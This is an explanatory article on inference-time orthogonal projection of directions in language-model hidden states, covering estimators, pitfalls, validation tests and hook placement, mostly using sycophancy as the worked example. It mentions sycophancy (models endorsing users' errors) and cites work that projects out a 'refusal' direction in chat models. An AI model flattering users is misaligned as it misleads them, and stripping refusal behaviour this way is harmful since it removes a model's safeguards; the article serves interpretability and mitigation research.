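# Projecting Out Unwanted Directions in Model Representations at Inference Time: The Method and Its Side Effects

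## Hidden states, directions and orthogonal projection

Projecting out a direction is a way to change what a neural network does while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A network turns its input into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Many concepts and behaviours, such as the gender of a noun, the sentiment of a film review or a chat model's refusal of a request, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. To reduce a behaviour, an engineer estimates its direction, then subtracts the part of every vector that lies along it. Researchers also call the operation directional ablation, or concept erasure when they want to hide a piece of information.

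Orthogonal projection is school geometry and its formula fits on one line, but it takes longer to explain what the vectors are and why subtracting a vector's component along one direction should affect a model's behaviour.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, vectors of 2,880 numbers and 36 layers (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

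Like nearly all current language models it is a transformer. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a second part (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

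x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

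A hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 hidden states in gpt-oss-120b, or about 104 million numbers. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). The 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have vectors of 2,880 to 8,192 numbers.

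Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Transformers may therefore already delete information this way. The stream also has no preferred axes. If we rotated the whole space and rotated the matrices that act on it to match, we would get the same model. A single coordinate of a hidden state need not mean anything alone, so researchers look for directions that mix many coordinates.

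Many writers call any vector inside a transformer an "embedding", which can cause confusion. In the narrower sense, an embedding is a single vector that represents a whole word, text or image and is used for comparison with other embeddings. A search engine, for example, can embed a query and rank documents by how close their embeddings are to it. A hidden state is an intermediate result for one token in one context. "Bank" starts from the same vector in "river bank" and in "the bank lent it", but its hidden states become different as attention adds information from the neighbouring words. The layers that run after a hidden state is edited can restore what the edit removed, whereas an edited embedding is only compared with other embeddings.

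### Concepts as directions

The best-known evidence that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings from 2013, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If many such pairs differ by about the same vector, that vector gives a direction for gender.

The general claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as a weighted sum,

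f(x) = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

where f(x) is the vector for a text x, each a is the fixed direction of one concept, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The terms above zero would include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Nearly all the other z's are zero. This sparsity lets a model hold far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, though the directions then cannot all be perpendicular and some must overlap, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

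*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in two of the models the survey covers, and the numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral in three others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformers but accepts that many features are approximately linear. Many features support the weak version, including sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places.

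Lee and colleagues make the fair objection that the weak version is hard to refute and that a success with one feature in one model is weak evidence about other features or models. Their most instructive example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states, could tell black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead used probes to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. The network had encoded the stones linearly, but according to whose turn it was instead of by color.

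Newer evidence also suggests that the directions are more than artefacts of the method that finds them. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break vectors down into sums like the one above, on the output of two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Embedding models produce one vector per text, so this is only indirect evidence about hidden states.

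Projection can work without the strong version, as long as the behaviour in question varies mostly along one or a few lines at the edited layers. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) states that projection and vector arithmetic would not work well if features such as sentiment or gender were not roughly linear. For the circle of weekdays, deleting one direction would fail because it flattens the circle to a line along which most of the days remain distinguishable. Only deleting the whole plane of the circle removes them.

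### The projection formula

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, and a unit vector is one of length one. When r is a unit vector, h·r is the distance that h reaches along r, with a minus sign if it reaches the other way. This number is the component of h along r. Projecting out r means subtracting that much of r:

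h′ = h − (h·r)r

For example, the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of the hidden state h = (2, 1, 3) along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The projection removes this weighted sum of the first two coordinates without setting either coordinate to zero, though it changes the sign of the second.

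The projection also shortens the vector, from √14 (about 3.74) to √10 (about 3.16). The squares add up (14 = 4 + 10) because the removed part and the remainder are perpendicular. The change in length matters when a later step rescales vectors to a standard length, as gpt-oss does before each attention and MLP part. The projection left the third coordinate at 3, but that coordinate has gone from 80% of the vector's length to 95%, so it is larger after rescaling than it would have been without the projection. This three-dimensional example exaggerates the effect. Here the projection removed 4/14 of the squared length, whereas a randomly chosen direction in a space of 2,880 dimensions holds on average 1/2,880 of a vector's squared length. Directions along which hidden states vary a lot hold much more.

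If the direction vector v does not have length 1, the formula becomes h − (h·v / v·v)v. With v = (3, 4, 0), which points the same way as r, the fraction is 10/25 and the result is again (0.8, −0.6, 3).

h′ is the nearest vector to h that has no component along r. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) give this in *Null It Out* as the reason to prefer an orthogonal projection, which they call the least harmful linear way to remove the information a given classifier uses. "Least harmful" here refers to distance, which weights all directions equally, but a model may depend heavily on a small component along one direction and hardly at all on a large component along another.

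Projection can remove several directions at once. If b₁, b₂ and so on are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, subtracting (h·b₁)b₁ + (h·b₂)b₂ + … from h leaves no component in the subspace they span. The vectors must be perpendicular because otherwise the part they share is subtracted more than once. For example, r and (1, 0, 0) overlap, and subtracting the component along each from the original h gives (−1.2, −0.6, 3), which still has a component of −1.2 along r. The correct result is (0, 0, 3). Software avoids this error by first replacing the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace, which *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does separately at each layer.

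### Projection and additive steering

The other common edit, additive steering, adds the same multiple of a direction to every hidden state. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes this as x + αd. With d = r and α = −2, steering the example vector (2, 1, 3) gives exactly the projected result, but the two edits give different results for any hidden state whose component along r is not 2. The table shows the component along r for three hidden states.

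| Component before | After projecting out r | After subtracting 2r | After subtracting 2r twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | −5 |

Plain projection sets a vector's component along r to zero, whatever its size, so it has no strength to choose and cannot overshoot. It doesn't change a vector that has no component along r, and applying it a second time has no further effect. Additive steering moves every vector by the same amount, including those that had none of the concept, and moves them again each time it is applied. It requires a choice of strength, and a large enough strength pushes the model towards the opposite of the concept.

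When the component along r is negative, as in the last row, projection *adds* some of r. Projecting out a gender direction therefore moves masculine and feminine words alike to the middle, where the component is 0. That point may not be neutral. If ordinary hidden states have a component near 5, then a component of 0 is unusual, and the edit produces a hidden state that the model seldom reaches.

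### From word vectors to chat models

The method began with word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-dimensional word vectors learned from Google News text. The analogy in their title held in these vectors as readily as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the differences within ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and found the main direction the differences shared. For words that ought to be gender-neutral, they subtracted each vector's component along that direction and rescaled the result to length one. Four years later, Ravfogel and colleagues showed that removing one direction was not enough, because a new classifier could often still recover gender from the resulting vectors. They repeated the projection, using a newly trained classifier each time.

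Later work returned to projecting in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection along the difference between group averages hid gender about as well as repeated projections and disturbed other words less. *LEACE* (2023) gave a closed formula for the smallest edit after which no linear classifier beats a constant guess, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses it as its main eraser. Meanwhile, the target shifted from stored information to behaviour. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presented projection alongside addition as a way to control large language models, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied it to 13 open chat models as they ran in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The early papers mostly judged success by whether a classifier could still find gender in the vectors,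 while the later ones judge it by what the model writes.

The method is appealing largely because it requires no retraining, adds little computation and stores only the direction. One projection in gpt-oss-120b takes 5,760 multiplications, so editing a token's vector twice in each of the 36 layers takes about 415,000. The model itself uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, at roughly one multiplication each, so the edit adds less than a ten-thousandth to the total. Switching the edit off restores the original model exactly, but the removed component cannot be recovered from an edited vector alone. Given only (0.8, −0.6, 3) and r, one cannot tell whether the component was 2 or 200.

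Researchers also use projection to test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. A probe that reads grammar or sentiment from hidden states shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Representation Engineering* compares removal to lesion studies in neuroscience, which measure how far performance falls when a part is taken out. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* makes the same point about recovering a property from a representation, and argues that removing the property during the computation does show that the output depends on it. But the output could also change because the projection removed something else that lay along the same direction, or because removing almost any component of that size would have disturbed the model. Careful researchers therefore repeat the projection with a random direction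 and compare the results.

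## How an unwanted direction is found

Researchers estimate the direction of a behaviour by running the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, recording the hidden states, and looking for a direction along which the two groups differ. One such behaviour is sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's mistake. For example, a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model replies that this is right. Here hᵢ⁺ denotes the hidden state in the i-th example with the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ denotes its counterpart without the behaviour, from the same layer.

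### Difference in means

The simplest estimator subtracts one average from the other and rescales the result to length one:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

r = v / |v|

If the examples come in pairs, v is also the average of the pair differences dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) used 100 such pairs for sycophancy. In each pair, a user states a wrong belief, one prewritten answer endorses it, and the other corrects it. Both answers follow the same user message, so its topic largely cancels in dᵢ. Any other consistent difference between the answers stays in v. If the endorsing answers are usually shorter and warmer than the corrections, v also contains some brevity and warmth.

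Averaging also reduces noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared directions computed from small samples with one computed from 500 pairs, using the cosine between them (the dot product of the two unit vectors, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular). With 100 pairs, the cosine was above 0.9 for most of the 36 datasets. These cosines are slightly higher than they would be for independent samples, because the small samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs.

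### The leading principal component

A second estimator looks for the unit vector v along which the pair differences are largest overall, counting both signs alike. It maximises

Σ (dᵢ·v)²

Difference in means averages the pair differences dᵢ, while this estimator takes the top principal component of the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ. That matrix equals d̄d̄ᵀ + C, where d̄ is the average difference and C is the covariance of the differences. When all pairs shift the same way, d̄d̄ᵀ dominates and the two estimators nearly agree. If the endorsing answer is much longer in half of the pairs and much shorter in the other half, length cancels out in d̄ but adds to C, so the principal component may point along length instead of sycophancy.

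Implementations differ in how they treat the mean of the differences. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that subtracts it first. If all the differences run from "without" to "with", this removes d̄d̄ᵀ, the shift that difference in means measures, and leaves only the scatter. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips the sign of each difference at random, which brings their mean close to zero without changing any of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ, so the shared shift is preserved.

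A principal component r has no natural sign, since r and −r fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, picks the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average projection. Additive steering needs this step, but projection doesn't, because (h·r)r stays the same when r changes sign.

The two estimators can produce very different directions. For sentiment in a Llama model, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.54 between their vectors, though steering with either one had similar effects. Projecting out each vector would still remove a different component, so the two aren't interchangeable for projection.

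### The weights of a probe

A linear probe learns a weight vector w and a constant b so that

P(behaviour | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

matches the labels as well as possible, and w / |w| then serves as the direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) obtained its sycophancy direction this way. It seems natural that the best direction for detecting a behaviour is also the best one to delete, but that is often wrong.

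*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains why with a distinction from neuroimaging. A probe gives a "filter", the direction from which one can read the concept most easily. Difference in means gives a "pattern", the direction in which hidden states move when the concept changes. A two-dimensional example shows the gap. Let s be the amount of agreement and n an unrelated quantity such as formality, and suppose the hidden state is

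h = (s + n, n)

Averaging cancels n, so the difference in means points along (1, 0). The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers s exactly. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2), so half of s remains in each coordinate. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, n), which does not contain s.

*Shaping & Monitoring* tested blends of the two directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which background and species are correlated. Results improved steadily as the blend approached the pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar result in language models. When side effects were held at the same level, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for steering. The gap was clear for truthfulness and sentiment but smaller for whether the model can answer a question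 correctly.

Probe weights also vary more from sample to sample than difference in means does. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) fitted sentiment directions on separate halves of their data. The directions from the two halves agreed better with difference in means than with probe weights in all 23 comparisons.

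Still, difference in means can do worse than a probe when the contrast is crude, because it keeps any component that all the contrasts share, which a probe can learn to exclude. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted directions for six properties by changing the prompt in six ways. One shared component, which it interprets as a signal that someone had modified the prompt, dominated all six mean differences. The probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, with no cosine above 0.15 in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model.

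### Subspaces from stacked differences

For concepts with more than two values, *MAxBench* (2026) computes the mean difference for each pair of values, stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix D, and applies a singular value decomposition, D = USVᵀ. The first k columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span a k-dimensional subspace capturing as much of the rows' squared length as possible. The seven days of the week give 21 pairwise differences, but these span at most six dimensions. The same method works on the individual dᵢ of a single behaviour, which is useful if the behaviour has several varieties. If the researcher chooses too small a k, part of the concept is left behind, while too large a k adds directions that are mostly noise.

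### What the contrast examples put into the direction

An estimator cannot separate the intended difference between two groups of examples from the other differences between them, so the choice of examples often matters more than the formula. For sycophancy, many comparisons are possible. *Defense-in-Depth* compares two written answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares the same question with and without a user's wrong suggestion, before the model has answered. That difference includes the effect of receiving any suggestion, whether or not the model goes on to agree.

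Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, derived a direction from the model's own cases, sorted by whether it agreed or disagreed with the user. Each topic came with two opposite user opinions, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Steering against agreement cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements by 14%, from a similar starting level, so the direction had captured agreement in general. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in subspaces that overlapped less than those from random splits of the data, but the direction projected equally onto both. Isolating sycophantic agreement requires examples that distinguish agreeing with a mistake from agreeing with a fact. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) makes this distinction with questions that have a known correct answer, such as 18 − 12, but it found no such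 standard for excessive praise.

The direction can just as easily pick up the topic of the examples used to find it. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested ten concepts, drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The mean-based direction then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Subtracting the topic component restored the score, so the direction still contained the concept.

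A direction can be consistent across samples and still measure almost nothing but sentence length. In one of Said and colleagues' tests, on Yoruba text, the direction from one half of the data had a cosine of 0.943 with the direction from the other half, but its overlap with a direction separating long sentences from short ones was 0.997.

Directions extracted from multiple-choice examples can pick up the answer letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, extracted directions from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters and steered again with the same directions. The scores mostly followed the old letters. When "expected" moved to A, the shift towards the old letters was 3.00 on their log-likelihood scale, and the shift towards the intended meanings was −0.33. On a different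 dataset, of moral judgements about actions, the shift towards the intended meanings was larger, so the problem is common but not universal. Changing the estimator doesn't solve it, since *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that principal components picked up the output label just as mean differences did.

The usual remedy is to match the examples. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences with the same length, topic and syntax for each of five personality traits. Matching only controls for differences someone thought of, so Said and colleagues also measure how much the direction they find overlaps with a length direction, and reject layers where the overlap exceeds 0.15.

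### Which token and which layer

Each token has its own hidden state, so the researcher must pick one or average several. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because its hidden state contains information from the whole prompt, gathered through attention, and the model has not yet written anything. An average over the response captures the model's state while it carries out the behaviour, but also reflects the words it has written.

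The evidence favours no single rule:

- For steering towards moods in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reached about 73% accuracy with the marker that opens the speaker's label and 99% with the marker that closes it.
- *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) got no reliable steering from the last prompt token, but did from an average over the prompt.
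- *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also did better with averages, perhaps because every word of a sentence shows which language it is in.
- Said and colleagues found the last token more consistent than averages for sentiment in English and Hausa, with mixed results in Yoruba.
- In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes trained at several positions pointed in essentially the same direction.

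Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, built two sycophancy directions for one Qwen model from paired instructions, one asking for sycophancy and one against it. They took one direction from the end of the prompt at layer 15 and the other from the response average at layer 20, choosing both layers by testing on held-out questions. Steering along the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions. The response direction closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%. The two edits also differed in layer and in where they were applied, so these figures don't show whether the prompt or the response yields the better direction. But combining the directions would probably have added less if both had captured the same thing.

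The layer matters because a concept's direction changes as it passes through the network. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracked 17 concepts in 29 models. The difference-in-means directions at the start and end of the layers in which a concept took shape had an average cosine of only 0.285, whereas sampling noise alone would have given about 0.97. Most researchers try several layers and keep the one that works best on held-out examples. How well a concept can be predicted from a layer is a poor guide to how well steering will work there. In Buchan's model, layer 24 still predicted agreement fairly well, but steering there had almost no effect.

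### The same words under two descriptions

Both length and wording would cancel if the two members of a pair contained exactly the same response. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, achieves this with contrastive teacher forcing. ("Teacher forcing" means feeding a model a fixed text instead of letting it write its own.) Nadaf wanted to know why training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, and looked for a "reckless speaker" representation that existed before any such training. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with hidden states of 5,120 numbers. The procedure has four steps:

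1. The model writes one response to a user's question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).
2. It then reads this response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. A check on every pair confirms that the response tokens are identical.
3. For each of 24 middle layers, Nadaf averages the hidden states over the response tokens and subtracts the second average from the first.
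4. Twelve pairs of descriptions give 12 × 24 = 288 difference vectors for one domain. A singular value decomposition of the stack yields four perpendicular directions, a rank-4 subspace.

For sycophancy, the two descriptions might be of someone who goes along with other people's errors and someone who corrects them.

Nadaf repeated this in medicine, finance, sports and code, and compared the four subspaces by the average squared cosine of the angles between them:

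overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

Identical subspaces score 1, and random ones average 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The persona subspaces scored 0.513. As controls, Nadaf built style subspaces (formal against casual, terse against florid) and topic subspaces in the same way. The topic subspaces scored 0.455 across domains, and the style subspaces scored 0.801, well above the persona subspaces.

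Formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code, so a style contrast will score high whether or not the persona subspace captures style. The higher score for style therefore doesn't show that the persona subspace is really a style subspace. Checking whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions is a better test. Nadaf merged the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each kind of contrast. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, both under a limit of 0.30 set in advance. About four fifths of the persona core therefore lies outside style, but 0.182 is still over a hundred times the overlap expected by chance, so a reckless speaker also seems to write a little differently.

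The method has limitations, and the results come from only one model. The system prompts still differ in wording and length, and attention carries information from them into the response tokens. The model may also encode the description without acting on it. Because 24 layers are stacked, some of the four directions may capture a single contrast that has rotated with depth, as Henry's results would suggest.

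### Testing a candidate direction

A direction must at least be tested on held-out examples, which were not used to find it. With 5,120 dimensions and 100 examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss, so success on the examples that produced a direction is no evidence for it. Several conversations about the same question are near copies, so they all have to go on the same side of the split.

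Fitting the direction separately on two halves of the data shows whether it is reproducible. It can fail this test even when a probe works. In one small Gemma model reading Yoruba, Said and colleagues' probe predicted sentiment with 62.5% accuracy, but directions from separate halves had a cosine of only 0.101. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the agreement between halves as a ceiling when comparing different directions. If two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only 0.8, a cosine of 0.7 between two supposedly different directions is hardly evidence that they differ. Agreement between halves is not enough on its own, as the sentence-length direction showed.

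The remaining tests change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, combined most of them to study another harmless behaviour, asking for clarification instead of answering. Llama 3.3 70B did this on 42 of 100 prompts. A probe predicted which ones from the hidden state at the last prompt token, with 87% balanced accuracy on held-out prompts, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on a much smaller model, which had written none of the responses, still reached 72%, which means that much of the signal came from the ambiguity of the prompts.

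Jalal-Kamali next fitted a difference-in-means direction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Adding the direction at seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, moved the rate of clarification requests from 0% to 86%. At the greatest strength, the added vector was about as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, and a change that large could produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Projecting the direction out, which tests whether the model relies on it, cut clarification requests from 44 to 14 in 100 across both halves. Projecting out a random direction left 42, although it changed the wording of 86 responses. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for a probe-like alternative.

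Comparing a candidate direction with random ones is a weaker test than it seems. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B, adjusting the strength of every edit so that all disturbed unrelated text equally. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect. But random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to the candidate, so beating them shows only that the candidate is better than an arbitrary edit. Luo and colleagues therefore also swapped the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs and recomputed the direction. Four of 320 such directions beat the original, enough for it to fail their strict test. But all four had cosines above 0.8 with the original, so they were largely copies of the direction that the swaps were meant to remove.

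Projection makes the first problem worse because a random direction holds such a small share of a hidden state that deleting it barely changes the state. Henry found that projecting out a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two groups of hidden states by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions, but did not treat the ratio as an effect size because it grows with the width of the model. A fairer control would remove a direction that carries as much of the hidden states as the candidate does. Nadaf's random subspaces match the persona subspace in rank and layers but, as Nadaf acknowledges, not in how much of the hidden states they carry.

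### A direction that failed the tests

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that corresponds to giving in under pushback. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answer trivia questions, responded with one of four objections, such as "Are you sure?", and had the models answer again. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama did so 43.1% of the time.

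The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the second answer. Models switch answers more on some questions than on others, so the researchers compared only within questions. For each question on which a model gave in to some objections and withstood others, they took the average hidden state when it gave in and subtracted the average when it held firm. They then averaged these differences over questions (48 for Qwen and 40 for Llama) to get the direction. They scored each question using a direction fitted on the others. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in projects further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, with 0.5 being chance. They set 0.70 as the lowest usable score before the test.

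The best layer reached 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. With labels shuffled within each question, the cut-off for distinguishing a result from noise was 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama, so Qwen's direction was barely distinguishable from noise and Llama's was not. The same procedure perfectly separated prompts with pushback from those without it, scoring 1.000 in both models, so it could find a strong direction when one existed. This control also shows how easily researchers using a carelessly chosen contrast could mistake the presence of an objection for the tendency to give in to it.

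In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction scored 0.814 on its own training data but 0.53 on held-out questions, so the result would have looked like a success without the held-out test.

Aamir and Bin Adil did not project the direction out, because their plan allowed this only if it passed their test. Their result covers one token position, single directions and two very small models. They note that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* could steer sycophancy through a few attention heads but only poorly through the residual stream, so they may have searched the wrong part of the model. Luo and colleagues' direction shifted answers in a Qwen model about nine times as large, though on forced choices instead of replies to pushback. Testing a larger model or using more than 48 questions might still reveal a usable direction for giving in.

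## Applying the projection while a model runs

Suppose r is a direction for sycophancy that has passed the tests above, and a user asks a chat model to confirm that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. To project out r, an engineer attaches functions called hooks to points inside the network. When the computation reaches one of these points, the hook replaces the current hidden state h with h − (h·r)r. The engineer has to decide where to put the hooks and how much of the component along r each one subtracts.

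### One token's path through the layers

The model looks up a vector for the last token of the user's question, and a first hook removes that vector's component along r. The attention part of layer 1 reads the edited vector together with those of the earlier tokens and adds its output to it. That output may have a component along r, so a second hook removes this component from the sum. The MLP reads the result and adds its output, and a third hook repeats the projection before layer 2 begins. With two projections per layer after the first, no attention part or MLP reads a vector with a component along r.

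Arditi and colleagues used this arrangement, removing the same direction at every layer and token position. When they added the direction instead, they did so at a single layer. An added vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, but any later layer can write a removed component back in.

The hooks edit every token, including those in the prompt, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the hooks edited only the answer, attention could still read the component from the prompt's unedited vectors and write that information along another direction, where the projection would not remove it. Models also store some of attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens (the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them for each new token. If the hooks run from the start, these stored results also come from edited vectors.

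### Later layers can write the component back

An edit at one layer removes only the component that earlier layers have written. Suppose the first ten layers have built up a component of 3 along r, and a hook after layer 10 sets it to 0. The hidden state still holds the user's claim and the tone of the question along other directions. If layer 11 uses these to compute a new component of 2 along r, layer 12 receives that component and the edit has little effect.

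*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers projected out part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and trained new probes on them. The new probes lost only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was in the first seven layers, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points when it was in the later layers.

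The trend reversed when the researchers hid the word from the model. After removal at the second layer, accuracy in later layers was between 32.7% and 42.1%. The researchers did not explain the difference. Perhaps the identity of a visible word survives the projection, so later layers can recover its part of speech, while they have less information about a hidden word.

A similar effect appears in merged models, which combine the weight changes of two specialised versions of a model. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, isolated the part of a merged model's hidden state that the sum of the two versions does not account for, and subtracted it at one layer. Later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its original length unless the subtraction came near the output. Zhu's component is a different vector for each prompt, so the result is only analogous to removing a fixed direction,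 but in both cases the weights that produced the component remain in the model and can produce it again.

Adding a direction often works better than removing it, perhaps also because later layers can rewrite what was removed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that adding eight directions to neutral hidden states recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for one kind of sycophancy, while removing them from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. The paper concludes that the model represents sycophancy redundantly. However, it tested one layer at a time, so later layers could also have restored the removed directions.

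The usual solution is to repeat the projection at every layer. Jalal-Kamali did this with Llama 3.3 70B, taking the direction for asking clarifying questions from layer 40 and projecting it out at all 80 layers. Without a test of the projection at layer 40 alone, the experiment does not show how much of the drop in clarification requests came from the repetition.

Projecting a concept out at more layers doesn't always remove more of it. Henry projected concepts out of three models at every combination of several layers, fitting a separate direction at each layer, and measured how far apart examples with and without the concept remained at the final layer.

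- The deepest layer was the most effective single site in 40 of 42 cases. This is unsurprising, since it left the fewest layers in which the model could rebuild the concept before the measurement.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, editing all the sites together beat the best single site in 13 of 16 cases.
- In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, it did so in none of 26.

Henry suggests that the directions stored for later layers may no longer fit once earlier layers are edited, because each direction came from the unedited model and an early projection changes the hidden states that reach later layers. Henry could not separate this effect from a real property of the two models, and measured only hidden states, not the text the models generated.

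When the projection is applied after the last layer, no later layer can write the direction back in, but the edit comes too late to affect most of the computation. Dang and Ngo (2026) point out in *Centered Ablation* that such an edit never enters the key-value cache and changes only the scores for the next token. It can therefore influence later tokens only through the token the model picks.

### One direction everywhere or a direction for each layer

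A concept's direction rotates with depth, so it matters which layer's direction the hooks use. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, most directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the same concept's direction two layers away, and by eight layers the similarity was close to that of random vectors. A direction from layer 40 may therefore be a poor match for the same concept at layer 60.

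Using a single direction r guarantees that no part of the network receives any input along r, but it misses the concept wherever the concept lies along a different direction. Separate directions follow the concept's rotation, but they require more estimates, each with its own noise, and introduce the staleness problem that Henry describes. None of these studies directly compares how the two approaches affect the text a model generates.

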